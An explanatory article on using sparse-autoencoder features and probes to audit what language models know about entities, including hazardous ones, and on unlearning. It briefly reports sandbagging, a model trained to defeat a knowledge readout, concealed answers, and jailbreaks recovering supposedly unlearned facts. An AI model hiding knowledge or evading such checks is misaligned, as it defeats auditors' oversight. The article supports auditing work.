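# Can feature activations verify what a model knows about specific dangerous entities?

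## What would it mean to verify that a model knows something about an entity?

A large language model learns to continue text from an enormous number of examples, and in the process it picks up facts about entities, which are specific named things such as people, places, organisms and substances. It may learn who designed a bridge, where a singer was born, or which microbe causes a disease. Most of these facts are harmless, but a few could help someone hurt a great many people, and developers and governments would like to know whether a given model has learned them. Outside auditors are taking on part of that work. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

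The simplest audit is to ask the model. A correct answer that would have been hard to guess is strong evidence that the model knows the fact. Refusals and wrong answers are harder to interpret. A model may refuse because of safety training even though it knows the answer. It may answer wrongly because it never saw the fact in training, because it saw the fact but cannot recall it, or because it is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, starts from the problem that a model that hides an answer and a model that never had it can produce the same wrong output. Reading the outputs more carefully may not resolve this. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, trained classifiers to tell from a model's writing whether its prompt told it to hide a topic, and on models above 70 billion parameters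 the classifiers did no better than chance. This is why there is interest in examining a model's internals as well as its outputs.

Which entities count as dangerous is a question more for regulators than for computer scientists. The United States government keeps a list of "select agents and toxins", which the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* defines as biological agents and toxins that two federal departments have judged capable of posing a severe threat to public health, to animals and plants, or to animal and plant products. For the human-health part of the list, officials must consider the effect of exposure, how contagious the agent is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. Such a list is only a starting point for an audit. The names and much ordinary medical information about them are public, so a model trained on any medical text has probably encountered them. The concern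 is about a much smaller number of facts. Asking whether a model knows about an entity therefore combines many separate questions, one for each fact, and a test showing that the model recognizes the name may not show whether it knows the facts that cause concern.

### What there is to look at inside a model

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers, each of which adjusts it based on the surrounding tokens. An activation is the list for one token at one layer, a vector that often has several thousand entries. The layers compute activations afresh for each text, using weights that were set during training and do not change with the input. A fact can be stored in the weights without being reflected in the activations until the model processes relevant text.

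One way to read activations is with a probe, a small predictor that a researcher trains to pick out a chosen property. To build a linear probe, the researcher collects activations $h$ from texts with known labels, say questions followed by right or wrong answers, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out close to 1 for the right answers and close to 0 for the wrong ones. (The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.) On new texts, the output serves as an estimate of whether the property is present.

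A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few ingredients, which it picks from a very large dictionary. Each ingredient is a feature: a direction in activation space that tends to go with one kind of content. Given an activation $x$, the encoding step computes one number per feature,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{enc} \cdot x + b_i^{enc}),$$

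where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The decoding step then adds up the feature directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its number:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training pushes the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ towards the original $x$ and penalises feature activity, so the network learns to use few features at once. A feature is active on a token when $f_i(x)$ is greater than zero, and a larger value means stronger activation. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that signal whether a model recognises a name. They used SAEs that also set positive values below a learned threshold to zero, and a feature in these SAEs still counts as active when its resulting value is above zero.

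*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three SAEs trained on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. One feature's strongest activations fell almost entirely on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist sights. Weak activation is therefore less informative than strong activation, and even strong activation shows only that the bridge is present in the text. Researchers chose the feature's label after training, by looking at examples. The training procedure doesn't require one feature per entity, or features that track what the model knows about a subject rather than the subject itself. The three SAEs also accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was not captured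 by any feature.

### Four senses of "knows"

Much confusion in this area comes from using the verb "know" for several conditions. The Volvo B58, a bus, is a convenient harmless example because *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on it.

| Sense | Meaning | For the Volvo B58 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The model internally treats the name as familiar, whether or not it can state any facts | The name sets off the same internal signal as other names the model has often met |
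| Expressed knowledge | The model gives the fact correctly in its answers | Asked who makes the bus, the model answers "Volvo Buses" |
| Encoded knowledge | The fact can be read from the activations, even if the model does not state it | A probe picks "Volvo Buses" out from among rival answers |
| Stored knowledge | The weights carry information about the fact, even if neither answers nor activations show it | The maker's name comes back after retraining on other facts |

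Recognition is the least demanding of the four. A model might have seen "Volvo B58" in hundreds of timetables and sale listings, and treat it as a familiar name, without being able to identify who built it. In practice, recognition is hard to separate from knowledge of such facts. Ferrando and colleagues had to sort entities into known and unknown by checking the model's answers about them, and they acknowledge that lucky guesses and failures of recall will have misclassified some.

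The gap between the knowledge a model encodes and the knowledge it expresses can be wide. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58, and sampled 1,000 answers. The model assigned a probability of about 0.76 to "BMW", presumably because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and never answered "Volvo Buses". The researchers then trained a linear probe, on other questions, to judge from the model's activations whether a proposed answer was correct. Given two correct and four wrong answers to the bus question, the probe ranked the correct ones highest, with "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

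In the bus example, the model sometimes answered "Volvo", possibly because the word appears in the question, so a correct answer can also be weak evidence of knowledge. The researchers had to add "Volvo Buses" to the list of candidates themselves. Their probe showed that the activations separate the right answer from wrong ones once someone supplies it, but not that the model can produce the answer itself. An auditor using this kind of test on a hazard must therefore already know the answer.

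Models can also store facts that they fail to recall when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and counted the fact as present if the model could supply it more than half the time in either of two such tasks. They counted a fact as known only if the model passed four questions, two of which ran in the reverse direction (for example, from a band's first venue to the band). The newest models they tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had 95–98% of the facts by the lenient test, but could not recall 25–33% of them without a chance to reason before answering. Calderon and colleagues call facts that pass the lenient test "encoded", but they measured this from behaviour alone, so it is closest to "stored" in the table above. Developers are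 likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for obscure technical detail. Even so, failing a plain question is weak evidence of ignorance. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), further training that added no new facts and only rewarded the model's own rare correct answers improved its recall, which supports the same conclusion.

A model's weights can also retain knowledge that probes of its activations don't detect. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points to models that had gone through RMU, a technique that disturbs a model's activations on hazardous text. Probes on those models score poorly, yet users can still extract the supposedly missing answers with jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. A probe reads the activations from a single run of the model, and the fact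 did not appear in those activations.

### Confirming knowledge and ruling it out

These gaps make "verify" ambiguous. An auditor may want to confirm that a model knows a fact or to rule it out, and the two goals require different things of a test. To confirm knowledge, the auditor needs a test that rarely gives a positive result when the knowledge is absent, and it doesn't matter much if that test misses many facts the model knows. To rule knowledge out, the auditor relies on a negative result, which is evidence of absence only if the test would very probably have detected the knowledge had it been there.

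A little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the model holds the fact, and let $m$ be the miss rate, meaning the share of facts the model does hold on which the test stays silent. Suppose, generously, that the test never gives a false alarm. Then

$$P(\text{holds the fact} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}.$$

If an auditor starts out 50% sure that the model holds a fact, and the test misses 30% of held facts, a negative result lowers that probability to 23%, which is useful. If the auditor starts out 95% sure, as would be reasonable for Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia facts in a leading model, the same result lowers it only to 85%. Getting from 95% down to 5% would take a test that misses fewer than three held facts in a thousand. These figures are for a single fact. One positive result can confirm that a model knows something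 about an entity, but showing that it lacks dangerous knowledge requires ruling out every fact that matters.

Nobody has shown a miss rate that low for SAE features, and few people have measured it at all. Templeton and colleagues checked carefully that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's strong activations coincided with the bridge. They found it harder to quantify how reliably a feature responds whenever its subject comes up, and largely left that question to later work. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this by having language models write new texts that resembled the ones on which a feature was active. Many features with a clear meaning often failed to respond to the new texts, even though human raters agreed that the texts resembled the originals. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven varieties of SAE. This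 is a problem because a larger dictionary is the natural choice when looking for a feature as specific as a single organism.

A probe can miss knowledge that a model has. Dingeto's method shows a model a question with several candidate answers and reads from the activations which of them the model treats as correct. (He calls this recognition, but in the table's terms it is encoded knowledge.) In Gemma 2 9B, under instructions to answer falsely, the method found the concealed answer 85% of the time at layer 24 of 43, but in the early layers it did little better than on questions the model could not answer. An auditor who read only the early layers would have concluded that the model did not know the answers. Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the readout, and the model learned to do so while keeping its ability to answer. So when the readout finds nothing after unlearning, he takes this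 only as evidence that the knowledge is gone, and does not claim that further training could never bring it back.

### Unlearning, and what absence should look like

Unlearning is further training or editing that aims to remove chosen knowledge, such as dangerous facts, from a trained model. The forget set is the collection of facts or texts it targets, and the retain set is what the model should keep. Some researchers define unlearning more broadly. *K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, also covers methods that intervene while the model runs, for instance by altering its input. These methods leave the weights unchanged, so they may change the model's answers but cannot alter its stored knowledge.

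A model that seems to have forgotten a person may only be abstaining when that person comes up. To test whether the information is gone, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares the model with a reference model, a comparable model that never trained on the material to be forgotten. If unlearning has worked, the two should be hard to tell apart on that material. The TOFU benchmark consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each, which researchers teach to a model before trying to make it forget some of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them elsewhere, and producing a reference model takes only one more short training run on the remaining authors. Deeb and Roger set a stricter standard than matching behaviour, requiring that the weights carry no information about the forgotten answer after unlearning.

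*The WMDP Benchmark* is the usual test for real hazards. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Making a reference model without this knowledge would require filtering the dangerous material out of the original training data and retraining from scratch, which Deeb and Roger considered impractical given the size of the datasets. Without a reference model, an auditor who finds that a feature doesn't activate can't compare that result with one from a model known to lack the knowledge.

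## Can a feature show that a model recognises an entity?

Recognition is the least that an auditor could use a feature to confirm, and it is also where the evidence for features is best. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't, whatever kind of thing the name refers to.

### Finding the recognition features

They took 34,734 entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. For each entity, they asked the model for several attributes, such as a player's birthplace, a film's director or a song's album, and checked the answers with a loose text match. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

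Next they ran the model on prompts about these entities and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name. At that point the model has processed the whole name but has not started to answer. For a feature $i$, let $r_i^{\text{known}}$ be the share of known entities on which it is active, and $r_i^{\text{unknown}}$ the share of unknown ones. The separation scores are the differences:

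$$s_i^{\text{known}} = r_i^{\text{known}} - r_i^{\text{unknown}}, \qquad s_i^{\text{unknown}} = r_i^{\text{unknown}} - r_i^{\text{known}}.$$

A feature that was active on 80% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones, for example, would have a known score of 0.75. A high score could still come from a feature that only works for basketball players. The researchers therefore scored every feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and ranked it by its worst result:

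$$\text{known-entity feature} = \arg\max_i \, \min_t \, s_{i,t}^{\text{known}},$$

where $t$ runs over the four types. They chose the unknown-entity feature in the same way, and left out any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text. The scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The features that worked across all four types were also concentrated in the middle layers, and the researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta.

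In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Because the same feature covers films, songs and cities, it can show an auditor that a name is familiar to the model but not which entity the model has identified. Single neurons may be more specific than SAE features. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* that, for 131 of 200 popular entities, suppressing one early neuron matched to the entity selectively damaged Qwen2.5-7B's recall about it. The effect was weaker in other model families.

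The unknown-entity feature is also active on "Michael Joordan", which most readers would take for a typing error. Yet the neuron that Yona and colleagues matched to Barack Obama stayed the same under most misspellings of his name, and *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of how models label texts about public figures, found that current models reliably connect near-miss spellings with the intended person. A model may therefore have plenty of information about an entity even when the unknown-entity feature is active on the auditor's spelling of its name. Organisms and chemicals often have several names, so an auditor would need to test all of them.

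A more basic problem is the split into known and unknown, because most knowledge is partial. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, built a similar dataset of 3,669 entities. For 1,865 of them, Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one attribute but failed on at least one other. Ferrando and colleagues' rule would exclude some of these entities and count others as known despite the errors. The separation scores therefore come from clearer cases than a typical audit target, and "known" does not mean that the model had all the facts.

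### What steering the features does

A feature might separate the two groups without playing any part in how the model answers. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues added the feature's direction $d_i$ to the model's activations while it processed a question:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_i,$$

with the number $\alpha$ setting the strength of the push. They used 100 questions about unknown entities and the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which its developers had trained to decline some questions it cannot answer. Pushing along the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost every time. When the researchers instead altered the weights so that the model could no longer write anything in that direction, refusals fell sharply. Pushing along the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a non-existent player,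 Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals at all.

These interventions were strong, roughly twice the size of the activations themselves. They show that the direction can control refusal, but the feature may influence refusal less at the levels it reaches in normal use.

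Part of the mechanism involves attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In a factual question, certain heads in the later layers carry the entity's attributes from its name to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Pushing along the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name, even for a famous entity, and pushing along the known-entity feature increased it. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature had a significantly larger effect than nine of ten random features, but in Gemma 2 9B its effect was significantly larger than only one. The feature that ranked second in that model at separating unknown names from known ones had a larger effect than nine. The feature that best separates known from unknown names therefore doesn't always have the most influence on the model.

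The most important steering result for an auditor may be an example with a well-known basketball player. With the unknown-entity direction turned up, the model declined to answer a question about him, even though its weights, and therefore whatever it had learned about him, had not changed. An unknown-entity feature can thus be active even when the model has stored knowledge of the entity. An unlearning method that acted only on such a feature could make a model appear convincingly ignorant without removing any facts.

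### How far to trust a reading for one name

Separation scores describe large groups of names, while an audit may concern only one. Ferrando and colleagues provide a useful check by running the models on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. If the features were perfect, the unknown-entity feature would be active on every title and the known-entity feature on none. The last column below gives the minimum share of songs on which neither feature is active. It is 100% minus the sum of the other two columns, because the share with at least one active feature can't exceed that sum.

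| Model | Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | at least 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | at least 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | at least 10.6% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, which is good evidence that the features track something real. But the unknown-entity feature is a poor test of a single name. In both Gemma models it failed to activate on nearly half of the new songs, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the model recognises a name. In Gemma 2 2B, at least two songs in five activated neither feature, and an auditor would have learned very little about those titles.

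The known-entity feature is more informative when it is active. Let $p$ be the auditor's initial probability that the model recognises the name, $h$ the share of recognised names on which the feature is active, and $a$ the share of unrecognised names on which it is active anyway. Then

$$P(\text{recognises} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)a}.$$

Suppose, generously, that the feature activates on every name the model recognises, so that $h = 1$, and take $a$ from the songs. If an auditor starts out 50% confident that the model recognises a name, an active feature should raise that confidence to 94% for Gemma 2 2B and 82% for Gemma 2 9B. For an obscure entity, the auditor might start at 10%, and an active feature should raise that to 65% and 34%. Gemma 2 9B would therefore probably not recognise the obscure name even when the feature is active.

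Song titles may be an unusually hard case, because many are ordinary phrases or reuse the wording of older songs. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may overlap with the training data. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be correct recognition of a familiar phrase. The error rate for Latin species names could be quite different, and an auditor would have to measure it on invented or very recent species names. False familiarity also appears in the answers of much newer models. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of made-up names.

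The features might also be tracking how predictable a word is, which is simpler than recognising an entity. Once a model has read "Yellow", the next word of a famous title is easy to predict, so a feature that responded to predictable words would look like a known-entity feature. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues ran the models on ordinary web text and compared each feature's activation on a token with the probability the model had given that token. The highest correlation was 0.067, and they call the correlations negligible.

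That figure is a little less reassuring than it looks, because the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a signal that is nearly always zero cannot correlate strongly with a quantity that varies on every token. Even if the feature were active only on tokens the model had predicted with near certainty, the correlation would probably be not much more than 0.1. But other results count against the explanation that these features simply track predictability. In Llama the known-entity feature's correlation was just 0.003, and the unknown-entity features, which should be more active on improbable tokens if that explanation were right, had correlations that were about zero or slightly positive. Predictability may contribute to the signal in the Gemma models, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

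### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Suppose that the reading is right and the model does recognise the name. How much does it then know? A case in Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) shows how the two can come apart. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, by tracing which features contributed to each answer. (Their features come from a relative of the SAE that spans several layers.)

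In this model, some "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". In the Jordan case, features for known entities and known answers were active and suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers artificially activated the same known-entity features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Here, the known-entity features allow the model to answer, but the answer has to come from elsewhere.

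The features that let a model answer are sometimes active even when it lacks the facts. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan example were active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused instead. An auditor looking only at these features would have correctly concluded that the model knew something about Karpathy, but might also have inferred that it could name one of his papers, which it failed to do here.

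Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interesting effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The study also uses only a few individual prompts, so it shows that recognition can lead a model into a false answer but not how often this happens.

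The best evidence on frequency is Brzezinka's *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (July 2026), which tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka asked the models one-sentence questions, such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?", and measured their activations before they began to answer.

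He did not use SAE features. He trained linear probes, and he also measured how concentrated the activity was among the neurons of a layer, which requires no training. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$, its share of the total activity is $u_i = a_i^2 / \sum_j a_j^2$, and one of his measures of concentration is

$$\text{IPR} = \sum_i u_i^2.$$

This equals $1/n$ when $n$ neurons are equally active and the rest are inactive, so a higher value means fewer neurons account for most of the activity. His other measure was the entropy of the same shares, which is low when activity is concentrated.

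He reports how well these measures separate famous from invented names as an AUROC, the probability that a measure puts a randomly chosen famous name and a randomly chosen invented one in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the athletes, he also collected five answers per name and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, grade them. The two right-hand columns count the famous athletes for whom all five answers passed.

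| Bielik model | Famous vs invented athletes (concentration, AUROC) | Fully correct, strict grading | Fully correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Familiarity was close to its maximum even in the smallest model, while the number of athletes a model could describe without error rose steeply with size. The probes did slightly better, at 0.99 or above for every model. Famous athletes also separated from real but obscure ones at 0.97 or higher, so the results don't simply reflect the invented names being strange strings. Obscure and invented names were much harder to tell apart (0.70 to 0.82). A low reading therefore means that the name is unfamiliar to the model, and is a poor guide to whether the entity exists.

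An answer graded "not fully correct" could still show some knowledge of the athlete. The small models mostly got the athlete's identity right but added achievements that never happened, such as a world championship title for Lewandowski. The strict grading was also harsh, since it made no allowance for answers cut off at the length limit and counted any verdict the software could not read as a fail. The lenient grading, which allowed omissions and truncated answers but not major inventions, shows the same rise with model size. Both rely on a single family of grading models and on 42 athletes, so the exact counts matter less than the trend.

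The same measurements mostly could not pick out the famous athletes whom a model would describe correctly. A probe on the 11B model reached 0.93, but only nine athletes were in the "incorrect" group, and results across other models and grading thresholds were inconsistent. Brzezinka treats the 0.93 result as suggestive. Probes trained specifically to grade knowledge may do better, but a familiarity signal is not a substitute for them.

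To check whether this was peculiar to Bielik, he gave the same Polish questions to two sizes of Google's Gemma-4. Probes separated famous from obscure names with an average score of 0.94 in both, yet under strict grading the smaller model described only 3 of the 42 famous athletes correctly and the larger one 7. The familiarity signal was weaker for athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland, than for cities and writers, as expected if the signal reflects each model's own exposure to a name rather than general fame.

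The two families differed greatly in how often they refused to answer when they lacked the facts. The Bielik models refused twice across 2,520 answers. The larger Gemma-4 refused in all five attempts for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 invented ones, but also for 7 of the famous ones. So a model can have a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still almost never refuse to answer.

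*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for why models recognise entities much more often than they know facts about them, based on 557 factual questions about entities such as bridges, museums and universities. Models recognised an entity more often when more language editions of Wikipedia linked to it, with a correlation of 0.50. But the gap between knowing an entity's name and knowing a date, such as its founding year, widened as entities became more prominent. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, while only a few give the year it opened. A model seems to need enough mentions of each fact to learn it, however famous the entity is.

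The same probably holds for dangerous entities. A recognition feature could activate on the name of a well-known pathogen whether or not the model has learned the rarer details that worry regulators.

### Why a feature's label is weak evidence

The features discussed so far came from a deliberate search, followed by tests of what they do. An auditor might skip both steps and browse an SAE's dictionary for a feature whose label matches the entity. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features or more, so another language model usually writes the labels, which are short descriptions based on texts where each feature is active. Researchers then score each label by how well a model can use it to predict where the feature is active. A high score can make a label such as "penguins" look like a verified finding about what the audited model knows.

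Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the activations of both the trained and random versions and scored a sample of 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, with different noise each time the same word appeared, and scores fell to near chance.

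The control suggests that the random networks did so well because they turn the same word into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can find a direction that is active on that word. The features from these networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A feature active only on the word "penguin" would deserve its label and a high score even if the network had never learned anything about penguins.

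Heap and colleagues did find a difference between SAE features from trained and random networks. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract content. This did not happen in the random networks, but the usual scores did not reflect the difference.

The SAE itself can also be partly random with little effect on its scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language models intact (Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B) but fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normally trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's output through SAE features. The paper also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known components, some much more common than others. Three of the four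 types of SAE tested accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the components, nearly all of them among the most common.

The recognition features have better support than a label, because Ferrando and colleagues selected them by comparing known with unknown names and then showed that the features could change the model's behaviour. Both tests are necessary. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, found features in Llama 3.1 8B that were reliably more active when the model was confidently wrong than when it was confidently right. They switched off 137 of these one at a time, and for 68% of them accuracy barely changed. A feature identified only by its label has passed neither test, and even a feature that has passed both is evidence that the model recognises an entity, not that it knows any particular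 fact about it.

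## Can a probe measure how much a model knows about an entity?

A familiar name is a poor guide to how much a model can correctly say about the entity, as Brzezinka found with famous athletes. An auditor would learn more from an estimate of how many questions about the entity the model can answer. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities) to make this estimate from the name alone, before the model writes anything.

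### How KEEN works

Training the probe requires examples of both well-known and little-known entities. Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 entities from PopQA, a public set of factual questions, and used Wikidata to write an average of 5.3 questions about each, such as where Napoleon was born. They asked the model these questions and recorded $y$, the share it answered correctly for each entity.

Next they gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the entity's name, and recorded the activations on the last token of the name. They used three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way through the model, because earlier research suggested that an entity's attributes are easiest to read there. They rescaled every entry to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged the three layers into a single vector $z$. The probe is

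$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z),$$

where $\theta$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the squared difference between $f(z)$ and $y$ as small as possible. A score of 0.6 is therefore a prediction that the model will answer 60% of the questions correctly. Each model had its own probe, which the researchers trained on 2,223 entities, tuned on 555 and tested on the remaining 694.

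The table compares KEEN with a simple alternative, the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy rises in a straight line with the score. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in accuracy that the score explains, and the table lists the unexplained share.

| Model | KEEN: correlation with accuracy | KEEN: variation unexplained | Popularity: correlation with accuracy | Popularity: variation unexplained |
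|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.60 | 64% | 0.30 | 91% |
| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 54% | 0.32 | 90% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 59% | 0.28 | 92% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 59% | 0.27 | 93% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 66% | 0.25 | 94% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 64% | 0.26 | 93% |

The researchers also trained probes to predict what share of the claims in a model-written biography would be correct. The correlation between predicted and actual shares was 0.66 for Vicuna 13B and 0.77 for Pythia 12B, leaving 56% and 41% of the variation unexplained. Probes trained only on the short questions still reached a correlation of about 0.6 on the biographies, so they had learned more than patterns specific to one set of question templates.

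Popularity is a slightly stronger baseline than the table suggests, because a few pages attract enormous numbers of views, which tends to weaken a linear correlation. When Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of page views, KEEN still correlated more strongly in every comparison, but on Vicuna's biographies its lead shrank to 0.66 against 0.65.

### What a score means for one entity

These correlations are strong enough to find broad strengths and gaps in a model's knowledge, but too weak to audit what it knows about a single hazard. If scores and accuracies both followed bell curves, the probe would rank the better-known of two random entities higher about 70–74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

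Some of the unexplained variation comes from testing the model's knowledge with only five questions per entity. If a model could answer half of all questions about a film, its score on five random ones would typically be off by about 22 percentage points. KEEN may therefore be more accurate than the correlations suggest, but checking this would take many more questions per entity.

KEEN also tends to score little-known entities too high and well-known ones too low. For entities where the model answered at most half of the questions correctly, the scores mostly fell between 0.1 and 0.5. An entity can therefore score well above zero even if the model answered no questions about it correctly, and there is no obvious threshold below which an auditor could declare the knowledge absent.

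Even a perfectly accurate KEEN score would only give the model's average accuracy across questions about an entity. Gottesman and Geva point out that KEEN might predict 55% accuracy on Napoleon without showing that the model cannot name his military academy. Their questions cover things like birthplaces, genres and record labels, so a score based on similar questions about an organism would say little about whether the model knows its hazardous details.

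It is also unclear how much of the score depends on the particular entity rather than on its category. One version of KEEN translates the activations into words that the model associates with each name. "Movie" was one of the words that raised the score for Vicuna 13B. Four entities strongly associated with it had accuracies of 0.63 to 0.88, compared with an average of 0.45 across entities. Vicuna does seem to know a lot about films, so the word was a useful signal. But if a model knew a lot about one species of bacteria and little about the others, a probe that relied on the category would underrate that species.

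In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) used separate text-embedding models to convert true statements into vectors (lists of numbers). They then trained a linear predictor on these vectors to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would judge each statement correctly, which requires no access to Llama's activations. On statements from the DBpedia database, the predictor using the best embedding reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.61 using Llama's own activations. On a second database, the scores were 0.69 and 0.59. Each test set contained only about a hundred facts, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, a probe that predicts a model's answers well may have learned mainly which facts language models tend to know, so an auditor should compare it with a predictor that never sees the activations.

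### When a model's knowledge changes

Changing a model's knowledge can test whether KEEN tracks it. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 7B for each of 20 entities, using Wikipedia paragraphs about that entity. They then applied the probe they had trained before fine-tuning. On average, accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score rose by 0.18. A prediction based on page views or the wording of the name would not have changed.

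The extra training also made the model worse at questions about other entities, but the probe's scores for those entities barely changed. In 85 clear cases, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. Either the probe was out of date, or the model still encoded facts that it had stopped giving in its answers.

To find out which, they used activation patching, which replaces activations at one point in a model with activations from elsewhere. They took the activations for the entity's name from an intermediate layer of the retrained model and inserted them into its second-to-last layer, bypassing most of the layers in between. Accuracy rose by 0.24, almost to its original level. Inserting the retrained model's intermediate activations into a late layer of the original model worked about as well. The retrained model still encoded the facts, but its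 later layers prevented them from reaching its answers. For these entities, KEEN was a better guide to what the model encoded than the model's answers were.

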